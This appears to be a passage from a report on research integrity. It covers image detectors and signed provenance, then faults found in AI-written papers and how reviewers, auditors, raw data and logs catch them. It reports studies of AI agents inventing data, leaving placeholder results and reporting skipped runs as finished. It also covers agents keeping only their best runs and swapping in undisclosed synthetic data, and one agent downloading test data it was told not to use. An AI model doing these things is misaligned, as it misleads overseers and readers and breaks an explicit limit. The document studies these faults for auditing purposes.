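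### Claims for specialised detectors

The detectors in these two studies were designed for general use. Companies that sell image screening to publishers make much stronger claims for their own detectors. Proofig AI's *AI-Generated Image Detection* reports a catch rate of 97.68% for western blots and a false-alarm rate of 0.0020%. If both numbers held for journal submissions, and 2% of blots were fake, 99.9% of the blots flagged would be fake.

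The company measured the false-alarm rate on 250,000 real blots, so 0.0020% corresponds to about five mistakes. That is a decent sample if the images resemble those a journal receives. But the company doesn't state how many fakes it used to measure the catch rate, or which generators made them. For microscope images, it lists a catch rate of 95.41% and a false-alarm rate of 0.0093%, but on another Proofig AI page it advertises 98% detection accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. The two sets of figures may come from different versions or settings. At those false-alarm rates, the software would wrongly flag about one in 360 or one in 170 honest papers with 30 microscope panels each.

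Detection software has done worse in small outside trials. Shao and colleagues submitted a set of their generated blots to Proofig and its competitor Imagetwin, and neither flagged any as AI-generated. When Rossner ran Proofig on the article about fake nanomaterials, it missed the AI-generated pictures. Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, then got it to flag one figure. He told Chemistry World that the program is designed to raise very few false alarms, to avoid unfair accusations, so it may miss some AI images. Bik told Times Higher Education that both tools "have trouble" detecting AI images.

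The claims and the trials can both be accurate if the software is good at recognising familiar generators and poor at recognising new ones. Suppose it catches 10% of new fakes and its false-alarm rate is still 0.0020%. At 2% prevalence, 99% of the images it flagged would be fake, so an editor should take a flag seriously. But 1.8% of the images that passed would also be fake, compared with 2% before screening, so a pass would be little evidence that an image is authentic.

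There is good evidence that detectors struggle with unfamiliar generators. One detector designed for blots separated real from fake images in its creators' test set, but gave Shao's generated blots much the same scores as real ones. Shao and colleagues also tried 120 configurations of another detector, from Cardenuto's group. Their median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images passed, was 49.5%, when guessing would give 50%. A general-purpose detector called Effort did worse than guessing. It flagged about 18% of the generated blots and between 29% and 34% of the authentic ones, so an image it flagged was more likely to be real than one it passed.

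Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on a much larger scale in *SciFigDetect*. They built a public collection of 72,965 real scientific figures and 150,807 synthetic ones from two generators. Nine existing detectors, used without adjustment, caught between 0.2% and 15.3% of the fakes. When the researchers trained the detectors on figures from one generator, they caught 83.3% of that generator's fakes on average, but only 48.7% of the other's. Detectors trained on the second generator caught 87.5% of its fakes and 26.1% of the first's. The best detector trained on both reached an average accuracy of 95.6%, but this fell to about 72% after even light JPEG compression, which happens routinely when people save figures for manuscripts.

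An independent test of the commercial tools should use fakes from generators released after the vendor last trained its software, and authentic images from laboratories whose images the vendor has never had. Both sets should stay secret, since a vendor can train on a public collection and then do well on it. The tester should crop and compress the images as authors and journals do, and the vendor should set the threshold for flagging an image before the test begins.

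About 400 fakes of each type would be enough to estimate a catch rate to within five percentage points. Testing the false-alarm claim takes far more images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, the tester would need about 150,000 authentic blots to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.002%. A publisher with a large archive could supply them, starting with images that predate generative AI and that it has not shared with the vendor.

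### Signing the image at the instrument

Signed provenance avoids the need to judge an image by its appearance. When an instrument takes an image, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the signature is valid and that the image still matches the hash. The system in *Signing Right Away* (2025) also records the time and place of capture, and whether the image travelled from the sensor to the signing hardware by a protected route. It stores these details in C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where media files come from.

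Forging the signature is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), and a better image generator doesn't make it any easier. This is an advantage over detectors, whose makers have to catch up with each new generator.

But a valid signature does not prove that an image shows the experiment it is said to show. In the earlier example of a drug that lowers a protein, if a researcher lightened a band in an image editor, the altered file would no longer match its signature. If she passed off an old blot as a new one, the recorded time might expose her. If she put the wrong samples in the gel, or never gave the cells the drug, the imager would still sign the photograph, which would be genuine but show the wrong experiment. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says more generally that valid provenance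 data does not prove that content is true, and that trust in it depends on trust in whoever signed it.

Publication also separates an image from its signature. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the signed record, and authors normally crop and rearrange images to make a figure. A journal would therefore need both the signed original and the finished figure, and a person or program would have to compare them. Original instrument files are useful even without a signature, because they contain many settings that must agree with one another. Reeves-McLaren argues that this makes them much harder to fake than a finished plot.

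Some of the equipment already exists. Cytiva's *advancing scientific publishing through robust verification systems* describes free software that checks fingerprints in blot images, but only images from some of the company's own imagers. Cytiva says it can check up to a thousand images in seconds. DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, offers C2PA signing to manufacturers of microscopes and other devices. But many laboratories will keep older instruments for years, and a missing signature is weak evidence of fabrication while most honest images lack one. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which covers chest X-rays submitted to datasets, proposes a registry that records unknown origin as a separate category. An image that passes every pixel test stays in that category until the registry can confirm its source.

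The devices can fail too. In 2025, a flaw in Nikon's system let a camera sign images it had not taken, and the company revoked all the certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Some verification sites kept accepting these images, heise online's *Photo news* reports. A laboratory whose microscope had a similar flaw could lose the proof of authenticity for years of honest work.

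Despite these problems, signing images from an instrument looks more promising than checking them by eye. But many figures in AI-written papers will be graphs that a program has drawn from its own results. For these, the nearest equivalent to a signed image is a signed log of the computation, and its value depends on who holds the signing key. If the AI system that writes the paper can also sign the log, the signature proves only that the system signed its own account of the work.

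## What goes wrong in AI-generated research, and do reviewers notice?

In a paper by an AI scientist system, the tables and graphs come from files the system wrote while running its experiments. Many of the faults researchers have found so far are mismatches between those files and the paper. A system may report a result it never computed, or one it computed for a different experiment, and the paper looks normal in either case. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning and other computational fields, where a system can complete a project without a laboratory.

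### How the faults arise

AI models sometimes invent results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a machine sensor file that contained nine column headings and no data. The model reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that did not appear in the file and drew up a maintenance schedule.

A person who did this would probably face a misconduct inquiry. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may do it because its training rewarded finished work and seldom rewarded stopping. They tested part of this explanation by removing the pressure to finish from the models' instructions. The models made up data just as often but were more likely to admit it, so undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. Disclosure still helps an overseer, who can discard a result labelled as synthetic.

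An invented number can also come from placeholder code left in a program. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author. The paper reports a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5, but its code never measured success. The code added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Programmers sometimes write a line like this so that they can test the rest of a program. If nobody replaces it, its output ends up in the results table.

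AI agents can report work as finished when they have accidentally skipped part of it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked AI agents to write follow-ups to existing papers. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5, planned to test four variants of a method at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs against the schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started.

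Undisclosed data changes often begin when a file is missing. Chen and colleagues identified 99 false claims about data, and in about 65% of them the paper described real data while the code used synthetic data. If a dataset won't download, the system can generate a substitute so that the program runs. The substitute becomes misleading when the system later writes the paper from its plan without mentioning the change.

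Other changes look more like poor judgement. Yang and colleagues gave Kimi 2.5 Pro a series of flame speeds that should have fallen steadily with pressure but jumped at about 82 kilopascals. The model fitted its curve to the clean part of the data and presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion, without considering that it might be a measurement error.

Sometimes the number is real but belongs to another experiment. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced results in 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files. In one paper, the score of 0.9992 reported for the new method belonged to the method it was supposed to improve on. In another, a value of 1.57 for extra computation matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

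The researchers found 53 results without proper support, and 47 of them were real values taken from the wrong place. After weighting to represent all the results in the papers, the share of such misplaced values was 81%. The other six may not have been invented either, since an agent can compute a value and fail to save it. An agent's files can contain thousands of entries with similar labels, so copying the wrong one resembles a biologist pasting in the wrong loading control.

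Selective reporting is harder to excuse. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. According to NDTV, Shah, who audited two AI scientist systems with Ziming Luo and Kasirzadeh, also said that agents reported only the best of several runs.

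A system's design can produce the same bias even if the agent hides nothing. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that modifies a method until it beats an existing one, for up to 50 attempts. Suppose none of the modifications helps, but each has an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance of at least one apparent success is then 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The paper may report the winning run accurately, but a reader who doesn't know about the other attempts will take the result too seriously.

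An AI system can wrongly claim that an idea is new because its literature search was weak. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. The system labelled micro-batching, a well-established way of training models on small groups of examples, as new. It relied on simple keyword searches, which can easily miss an idea when other researchers word it differently.

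Better models can do good work and still overstate its novelty. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes a 2026 proof by OpenAI's Astra model that at least one group, a type of algebraic structure, lacks a certain property. The theorem was new, but mathematicians found that the proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which made the method less original than it first appeared. A model trained on a large literature may reproduce an idea without being able to trace its source.

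### How common the faults are

Studies of AI-written research give very different rates, largely because they count different things. The number of bad manuscripts in the first row comes from Liu and colleagues' summary of Beel's study.

| Study | Models | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 12 proposed experiments and the 7 resulting manuscripts | 5 experiments failed; 4 manuscripts had wrong or invented numbers |
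| Yang and colleagues | Seven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 runs of tasks that nobody could honestly complete | 15.6% misconduct; 34.2% including flawed work |
| Chen and colleagues | Various, in systems from 2024 to 2026 | 6,978 claims in 144 papers | 21.2% contradicted by the code or results |
| Lee and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 135 papers | 114 failed an integrity check |

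Beel's results come from one early system working on one topic, software that recommends products or films. Coding errors caused all five failures, and some of the experiments that did run made little sense. For example, one meant to save energy used more computing power. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so these numbers are a poor guide to current systems.

Yang and colleagues designed their 33 scenarios so that the only correct response was to admit that the task could not be done. The 34.2% rate therefore reflects how models behave when given impossible tasks and would overstate the rate in ordinary research. It also includes work that the researchers judged unsound but not dishonest. Outright misconduct occurred in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%), including one by Claude Sonnet 4.6, two by GPT-5.2 and 12 by Kimi 2.5 Pro. But when data were missing, every model made some up, and the models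 differed only in whether they disclosed it.

None of the models peeked at test data or chose flattering metrics in the scenarios that tested for this. They may have learned the best-known rules of data science without learning when to stop. These scenarios didn't test whether an agent would repeat an experiment and keep the best run, so they don't contradict the evidence of selective reporting.

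FabScore, the AI agent that Chen and colleagues built, lists the numerical results and figure labels in a paper, compares each with the code and saved results, and reruns the code if necessary. The researchers call any mismatch a fabrication, so their definition is broader than usual and includes bugs, wrong formulas and misattributed numbers. Nearly 80% of the mismatches concerned the experimental procedure. In the most common type, the code used simulated or fixed values in place of part of the experiment.

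Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore flagged in a sample of 30 papers, so false alarms are rare, but nobody has measured how many fabrications it misses. FabScore could not determine whether another 28.8% of the claims were fabricated, often because code was missing, so the true fabrication rate may well be above 21.2%.

The rate varied greatly between sources:

| Source | Papers | Papers with at least one mismatch |
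|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 81% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 10% |

In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 papers failed the integrity check, which was very strict. Scientists with ties to US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work and set conditions for it. A paper failed if it broke even one of the conditions on honesty and accuracy. Some breaches were serious, such as describing work the agent never did. Others were smaller, such as claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when there were nine. Only two papers had hard-coded results, the closest thing in this benchmark to plain invention.

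Even a careful agent will often fail when each paper has to meet many integrity conditions. Papers faced about 18 on average, and GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of them. If it had an independent 97.8% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 18 about 67% of the time, and it passed with 11 of its 15 papers (73%). An agent this accurate can still put something false in one paper out of three or four. How much that matters depends on whether the false statement affects the conclusion, which the pass rate doesn't show.

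### Whether newer models do better

The newest models did much better on this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check with 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. The other six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, failed with all 15 of their papers. Even GPT-6 Astra never produced a paper that met all the scientists' conditions for honesty, completeness and quality. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better, but none of these studies tested them.

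GPT-6 Astra also judged the submissions, including its own. To check for bias, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. Opus also rated the papers by OpenAI's models highest, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain the ranking. The overall pass rate is less certain, because Opus passed 12 of the 30 papers and Astra had passed six.

How developers use a model may matter more than which model they use. FARS, an automated research system whose first papers appeared in February 2026, had the lowest fault rate in Chen's comparison, although it is older than GPT-6 Astra. FabScore found mismatches in 0.4% of its claims. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system separates planning, experiments and writing, with checks on the work between stages. One agent reviews each experiment's plan before another carries it out, and the system keeps negative results.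 These checks may explain the low rate, but FARS also aims for narrow contributions, which are easier to carry out as described. Nobody has tested the same models on the same problems with and without the checks.

If numbers become more reliable, the remaining errors may be in what a paper concludes from them. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five AI-written papers by hand, two from their own system and three from a single coding agent. The numbers were almost always right, but some sentences went beyond what the experiments showed. For example, a system might draw a conclusion about "linear classifiers", a broad family of methods, after testing only one of them. Five papers are too few to establish a trend, but this kind of overclaiming is familiar from human research, and a reviewer can often catch it without seeing any files.

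### What human reviewers did

Reviewers have accepted several AI-written papers. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by the second version of The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. They accepted one of the three, and the company withdrew it before publication. NDTV calls it the first original research paper by an AI system to pass peer review. People had picked the three from a larger batch, and workshops usually have lower standards for acceptance than the main conference.

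Later that year, a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, won acceptance at a more selective venue, ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions, according to Yang and colleagues. They call the paper fully AI-generated, but Intology says people helped with the figures and formatting.

These acceptances show that AI systems can write papers that reviewers like. They are weak evidence about how often reviewers miss faults, partly because companies choose what to submit and which successes to publicise, and partly because a paper can deserve its acceptance.

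FARS gives a broader view because its developers kept the weak papers too. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of its 166 papers. They judged some papers strong, but often found narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with integrity. The reviewers knew they were assessing AI-written work, and two of them were also FARS developers, so the conditions differed from ordinary peer review.

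Experts who know a problem well have been harder to satisfy. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on the same questions as two unpublished conference submissions. The agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the submissions' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

The volume of AI-generated papers also makes reviewing harder. Yang and colleagues report that FARS produced its first 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours, at an average cost of $1,040 each. At the pace of untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial, three reviews of each paper would take about five and a half hours in total, so a journal would need more than two people reviewing day and night to keep up with one system.

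None of these cases measures how often human reviewers catch faults in AI-written papers. To measure that, someone would have to check the papers against their code first and then see which faults the reviewers had mentioned. Chen and colleagues did this for AI reviewers.

### Language models as reviewers

The Agents4Science conference used AI reviewers as well as AI authors. FabScore found 1,027 mismatches in 38 of the conference's papers, and the AI reviews had raised concerns about 142 of them (13.8%). The reviewers did best on false claims about data, flagging 52%, but they flagged only 10% of the much more common cases in which the code did not carry out the experiment the paper described.

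The reviews that raised a relevant concern usually relied on the text. In 63% of them, the reviewer noticed a contradiction within the paper, and in only 4% a difference between the paper and the code. An AI reviewer that works this way has the same weakness as a human one, because a false paper that is internally consistent has no contradictions to find.

The accepted papers had fewer mismatches than the rejected ones, so the conference's decisions may have favoured sounder work. But FabScore could not verify about two thirds of the claims in the accepted papers, compared with about a sixth in the rejected ones, so missing evidence could explain some of the difference in mismatches.

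AI reviewers may notice a problem and still recommend the paper. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, including some whose integrity they had questioned.

Language models have also done poorly when their only task was to find errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced the SPOT benchmark, which contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. No model tested found more than about 21% of the errors. Those models were current in 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

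In a more recent test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 individual numbers from AI-written papers, each with the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's files. The model rejected 34 of the 53 unsupported numbers (64%) and wrongly rejected about 5% of the sound ones. The 19 it missed were all real numbers from the wrong experiment, metric or run. This task was narrower than the one in SPOT, where models had to search whole papers for errors, so the difference between 21% and 64% doesn't measure how much models improved between the two tests.

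Tests with planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. Nguyen and Bagci's AI auditor flagged every citation they had deliberately pointed at the wrong paper and every claim they had deliberately broadened, with few false alarms. Yet it caught only three of the five overclaims that people later found in finished papers. After the researchers made their system list what each study had not tested, the auditor caught four. They had designed this rule after seeing those five errors, so it may work less well on new papers. A planted overclaim may also be more obvious than one a system writes while trying to summarise its results fairly.

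Better scores from AI reviewers don't necessarily mean better research. An automated reviewer gave papers from Miyai and colleagues' system a score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for earlier systems. The researchers still warned against using such systems directly. The risks they list include systems learning to raise review scores without improving the science, and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect.

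AI checkers may also favour their own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models can recognise their own text and prefer it. Most of the evidence on AI judges comes from short texts, so the preference may be weaker when a model has to check a long paper against its files.

If models' tendency to favor their own output extends to research papers, an AI reviewer could rate a flawed paper by the same model above a sound one by a person, and a system that revises its own drafts could stop revising too early. Adding more copies of the same model might not help much, because they may all overlook the same errors, as human reviewers may.

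## How much does access to raw data, code and logs help a reviewer?

Researchers found most of the known faults in AI-written papers by comparing each paper with the code and files behind it. Journal reviewers can rarely do this for papers written by people. The medical journal *Anaesthesia* is an exception. It began asking researchers for the individual patient data from their clinical trials, usually a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. One of its editors counted how often he found false data with and without these spreadsheets.

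### Patient data at one journal

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle counted data as false if he found copied tables or figures, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values or wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its problems would have led to a retraction had they come to light after publication.

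| | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

(Carlisle's breakdown by country adds up to 75 trials with false data, not 73, but the difference is too small to matter.)

Carlisle found false data 27 times as often when he had the spreadsheet, but that ratio exaggerates how much the spreadsheets helped. Until early 2019, he asked for data only if a trial already looked suspicious, for example because its results were incredible or its authors had submitted false data before. Such trials would have contained more false data than average whether or not he opened a spreadsheet. The journal then began asking routinely for data from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea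 and Turkey. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that it also asked for data from any trial it had provisionally accepted. *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), an editorial on Carlisle's paper, calls the 153 trials a "biased, select sample". Carlisle adjusted his comparison for the date of submission and for one statistical warning sign, but not for his other reasons for asking.

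A fairer comparison includes every submission, even those whose data Carlisle never saw. Before March 2019, he had spreadsheets for 5% of trials and found false data in 12 of 314 (4%). Afterwards, he had spreadsheets for 65% and found false data in 61 of 212 (29%). The share of zombie trials rose from 3% to 17%. The seven countries supplied 59% of submissions in both periods, so the increase did not come from receiving more of their trials.

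If false data were equally common in both periods, Carlisle found at most about 13% of the affected trials before the change. He may also have improved with practice or become more suspicious, which would account for some of the increase. He judged the trials by himself, and Ioannidis notes that other editors might have set a different threshold.

Carlisle found false data about as often in trials from elsewhere as in trials from the seven countries. When the journal routinely requested spreadsheets from the seven countries, he found false data in 48 of their 108 trials with spreadsheets (44%), ranging from two of 11 in Japan to all seven in Egypt. In the same year, he found it in 12 of the 29 trials from elsewhere for which he had spreadsheets (41%). But he judged only one of those 29 trials a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108. These rates may not hold for medical trials in general, because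 the journal did not choose the trials at random.

Spreadsheets help reviewers because they contain far more numbers that have to be consistent with one another than a trial report does. A report typically gives the average and spread of five patient characteristics, such as age and weight, for each group at the start of the trial. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, from a trial the journal had already published, Carlisle found whole blocks of copied data only after he sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

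Occasionally the manuscript alone was enough to reveal false data. In one trial, all 32 reported counts of patients were even numbers, which would have a chance of about one in four billion if odd and even counts were equally likely and independent. But most false data was harder to detect from the manuscript. Carlisle also ran a statistical test on the patients' starting characteristics, which should differ between randomised groups only by chance. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had unremarkable results on this test, so a journal that asked for spreadsheets only after a suspicious result would have missed most of the trials with false data.

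Bramley and colleagues later re-examined 209 trials from the second period. All 35 that they classed as problematic, their term for zombies, had patient data available. The trials without data may also have had serious faults, since the worst ones were usually impossible to see without it. From the manuscripts alone, the problematic trials looked much like the others, although they tended to have fewer authors and each took place at a single centre. A standard checklist for bias didn't distinguish them either, since 34% of them received its worst rating, compared with 44% of the trials with milder concerns.

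### Authors who don't send their data

A request for raw data can lead authors to withdraw a submission before anyone examines the data. In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports that as editor-in-chief of *Molecular Brain* he requested raw data, such as uncropped blots and the measurements for each sample, for 41 of 180 manuscripts. Authors withdrew 21 of the 41 without sending anything. He rejected 19 of the other 20 because the raw data were insufficient and sent the remaining one out for review, and the journal later published it.

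Nine of the 19 rejected manuscripts came back with only part of the data or none. In seven, the raw data did not match the results in the paper, and in two Miyakawa saw signs of duplicated or spliced images. He suspects that some of the missing data never existed.

But 40 failures out of 41 do not prove 40 fabrications. Some authors may have found it easier to go to a journal that did not ask for data, and some may have been put off because Miyakawa had also told them to correct their statistics. A mismatch between data and results can come from carelessness. Honest researchers also lose data. *Imagining the “open” university* describes an attempt to repeat 50 cancer studies in which many of the original authors were willing to help but had trouble finding their data. The 40 failures are also weak evidence about ordinary manuscripts, because Miyakawa asked for data only when results seemed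 "too beautiful to be true", for instance because a treatment had an enormous effect.

Routine requests have gone much better. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) followed 68 trials that *Anaesthesia* had sent for review. The journal requested patient data for all of them and received it for 59 (87%). Only one group withdrew. This makes it harder to attribute all of Miyakawa's 21 withdrawals to the trouble of finding files, though patient spreadsheets may be easier to assemble than old blots. People with something to hide may also have known to avoid *Anaesthesia* by 2023, when Bramley's study began.

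Bramley did not check whether the data were sound. But researchers on six trials reported errors in their own manuscripts after receiving the request, so asking for records can improve papers even if nobody at the journal reads the records.

Journals have less influence once they have published a paper. Fourteen of Miyakawa's 40 failed manuscripts later appeared elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that required or recommended sharing data with readers on request. When he requested the data for those 12, he got no reply for ten and a refusal for one. For the last, he received data for one sample per condition, although the paper described six.

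### What a log reveals

A spreadsheet contains the data behind a result, while an AI system's log can also contain the results the system left out. *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, a public collection of 558 such logs, stores nine fields for every step an agent takes, including its stated thoughts, the tools it used, what they returned, any errors and what prompted it to change course.

Selective reporting can be visible in a log but not in the paper. As in the earlier example, a system that makes 50 useless changes to a method will probably find one that looks better by luck. If it reports only that change, its paper might be identical to that of a system that made a single change, with the same code for the winning version and the same correct score. An auditor would need the log to find the other 49 attempts.

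In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Ziming Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this and three other faults in two AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. (This is a different Luo from the one who led the study of altered blots.) They asked each system to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes, a task they invented so that neither system could have seen it in training.

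| Fault | What it means | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Choosing test datasets that make a method look good | Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets listed; when shown earlier high scores, The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy ones |
| Data leakage | Letting test data influence training | Neither did this, but both sometimes used synthetic data or a subset without saying so |
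| Metric misuse | Reporting only the flattering measures | No sign of intent, but the order of the instructions affected their choices |
| Post-hoc selection | Choosing which results to report by their test scores | Both did this |

To test for post-hoc selection, the researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, then reversed the candidates' test scores and left the training and validation scores alone. Validation data is meant for choosing between versions and test data for a final check, so a fair selection step would have made the same choices as before. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score in 49% of trials, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

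### An audit with and without records

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given instructions for finding the fault in question. It judged the projects first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy with logs and code | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
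|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged faulty projects hardly more often than sound ones. If 10% of projects had a given fault, about 11% of flagged projects would have it, so a flag would be almost worthless. With the logs and code, 22% of flagged projects would have the fault, and the share among projects that passed would fall from nearly 10% to about 3%. For post-hoc selection, the catch rate more than doubled while the false-alarm rate barely changed, which would make sense if the logs listed the discarded experiments.

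A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high, and it applies to each fault separately. An auditor that checked a sound project for all four faults would raise at least one false alarm 77% of the time, if its errors were independent. Somebody would then have to examine most sound projects. The experiment also can't separate the value of logs from that of code, because the auditor received them together.

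Miyai and colleagues point out that the study covered early AI scientist systems that lacked modern coding agents. The auditor was also an early model, and newer ones do better in a similar test. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) present a research system that records every step. They took 50 claims from its report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol tried to identify the altered claims.

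They scored the auditor by F1, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (the catch rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The auditor scored 0.965 out of 1 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was close to useless for this task. However, the test favoured access to the record, because each altered claim contradicted something in it.

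### Faults added by hand

Altered claims may be easier to catch than natural mistakes, and the same objection applies to part of the experiment by Luo and colleagues. Data leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the projects their systems produced, so the researchers added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data.

Their results give some support to the objection. Logs and code raised accuracy by 34.5 percentage points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse, but by only 15 for benchmark selection and 16.5 for post-hoc selection, which the systems displayed without anyone planting them. The four faults also differ in other ways, so planting may not explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the average overstates how much records would help with unplanted mistakes.

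Records still help with faults that nobody planted. Carlisle planted none in his 526 trials. Nor did Alfaqeeh and colleagues, and Claude Opus 5.5 caught most of the unsupported numbers in their study with help from the agents' files. Queen and colleagues also found a serious fault they had not planted. Their system had downloaded the test data for a task on protein mutations, although they had told it not to. They used an AI auditor to trace the download to a particular round of work, then went back to the last clean checkpoint and reran the later rounds with tighter controls. A single discovery doesn't give a catch rate, but without the record they might have had to discard the whole project.

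### Fabricated raw data

People can invent a spreadsheet as well as a summary table. After Carlisle caught false data in one trial, the researchers told him that an uncredited medical student had made it up. He hadn't noticed the repeated sequences of numbers in that spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision. In another case, three trials by the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or height changed. He noticed this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together while writing his own paper.

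Carlisle's results show that an expert can catch many fabricated datasets, but only those with visible mistakes. Ioannidis says that Carlisle caught "the uneducated sloppiness" and that more skilful manipulators would escape. He adds that a trial can be flawed even if its spreadsheet looks clean. Researchers would have to plant skilful fabrications to measure how many get through, and none of these studies did. If AI can generate raw data to go with fake chemical spectra, as Schneider describes, asking for data may eventually deter only fabricators who don't use AI.

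In computational research, an auditor can catch some fabrication by rerunning the code on data from an independent source, because a made-up results file won't match the new output. An auditor can't repeat a laboratory experiment as easily, and even an image with the microscope's digital signature may show the wrong sample.

### Logs that leave things out

Neither AI experiment tested what happens when the log is wrong. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage, they also edited the logs to match, so the auditor had an accurate record of the fault. They acknowledge that their method may fail for misuse that never appears in the logs. Queen and colleagues altered claims in the report but did not change the record.

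Logs can mislead even if an agent isn't trying to hide anything. In Lee and colleagues' study, an agent skipped four planned runs but recorded that everything had finished. An auditor who read only that entry would have missed the skipped runs, but could have found them by comparing the original plan with the commands the computer had carried out.

A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the agent or outside software wrote each part of the record. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, the agent reports its own thoughts and confidence, and training may influence those reports, but software outside the agent can record its tool calls. If that software saves every command, an agent that omits 49 failed attempts from its notes still leaves evidence of them. But the software can't record work that the agent does on another computer.

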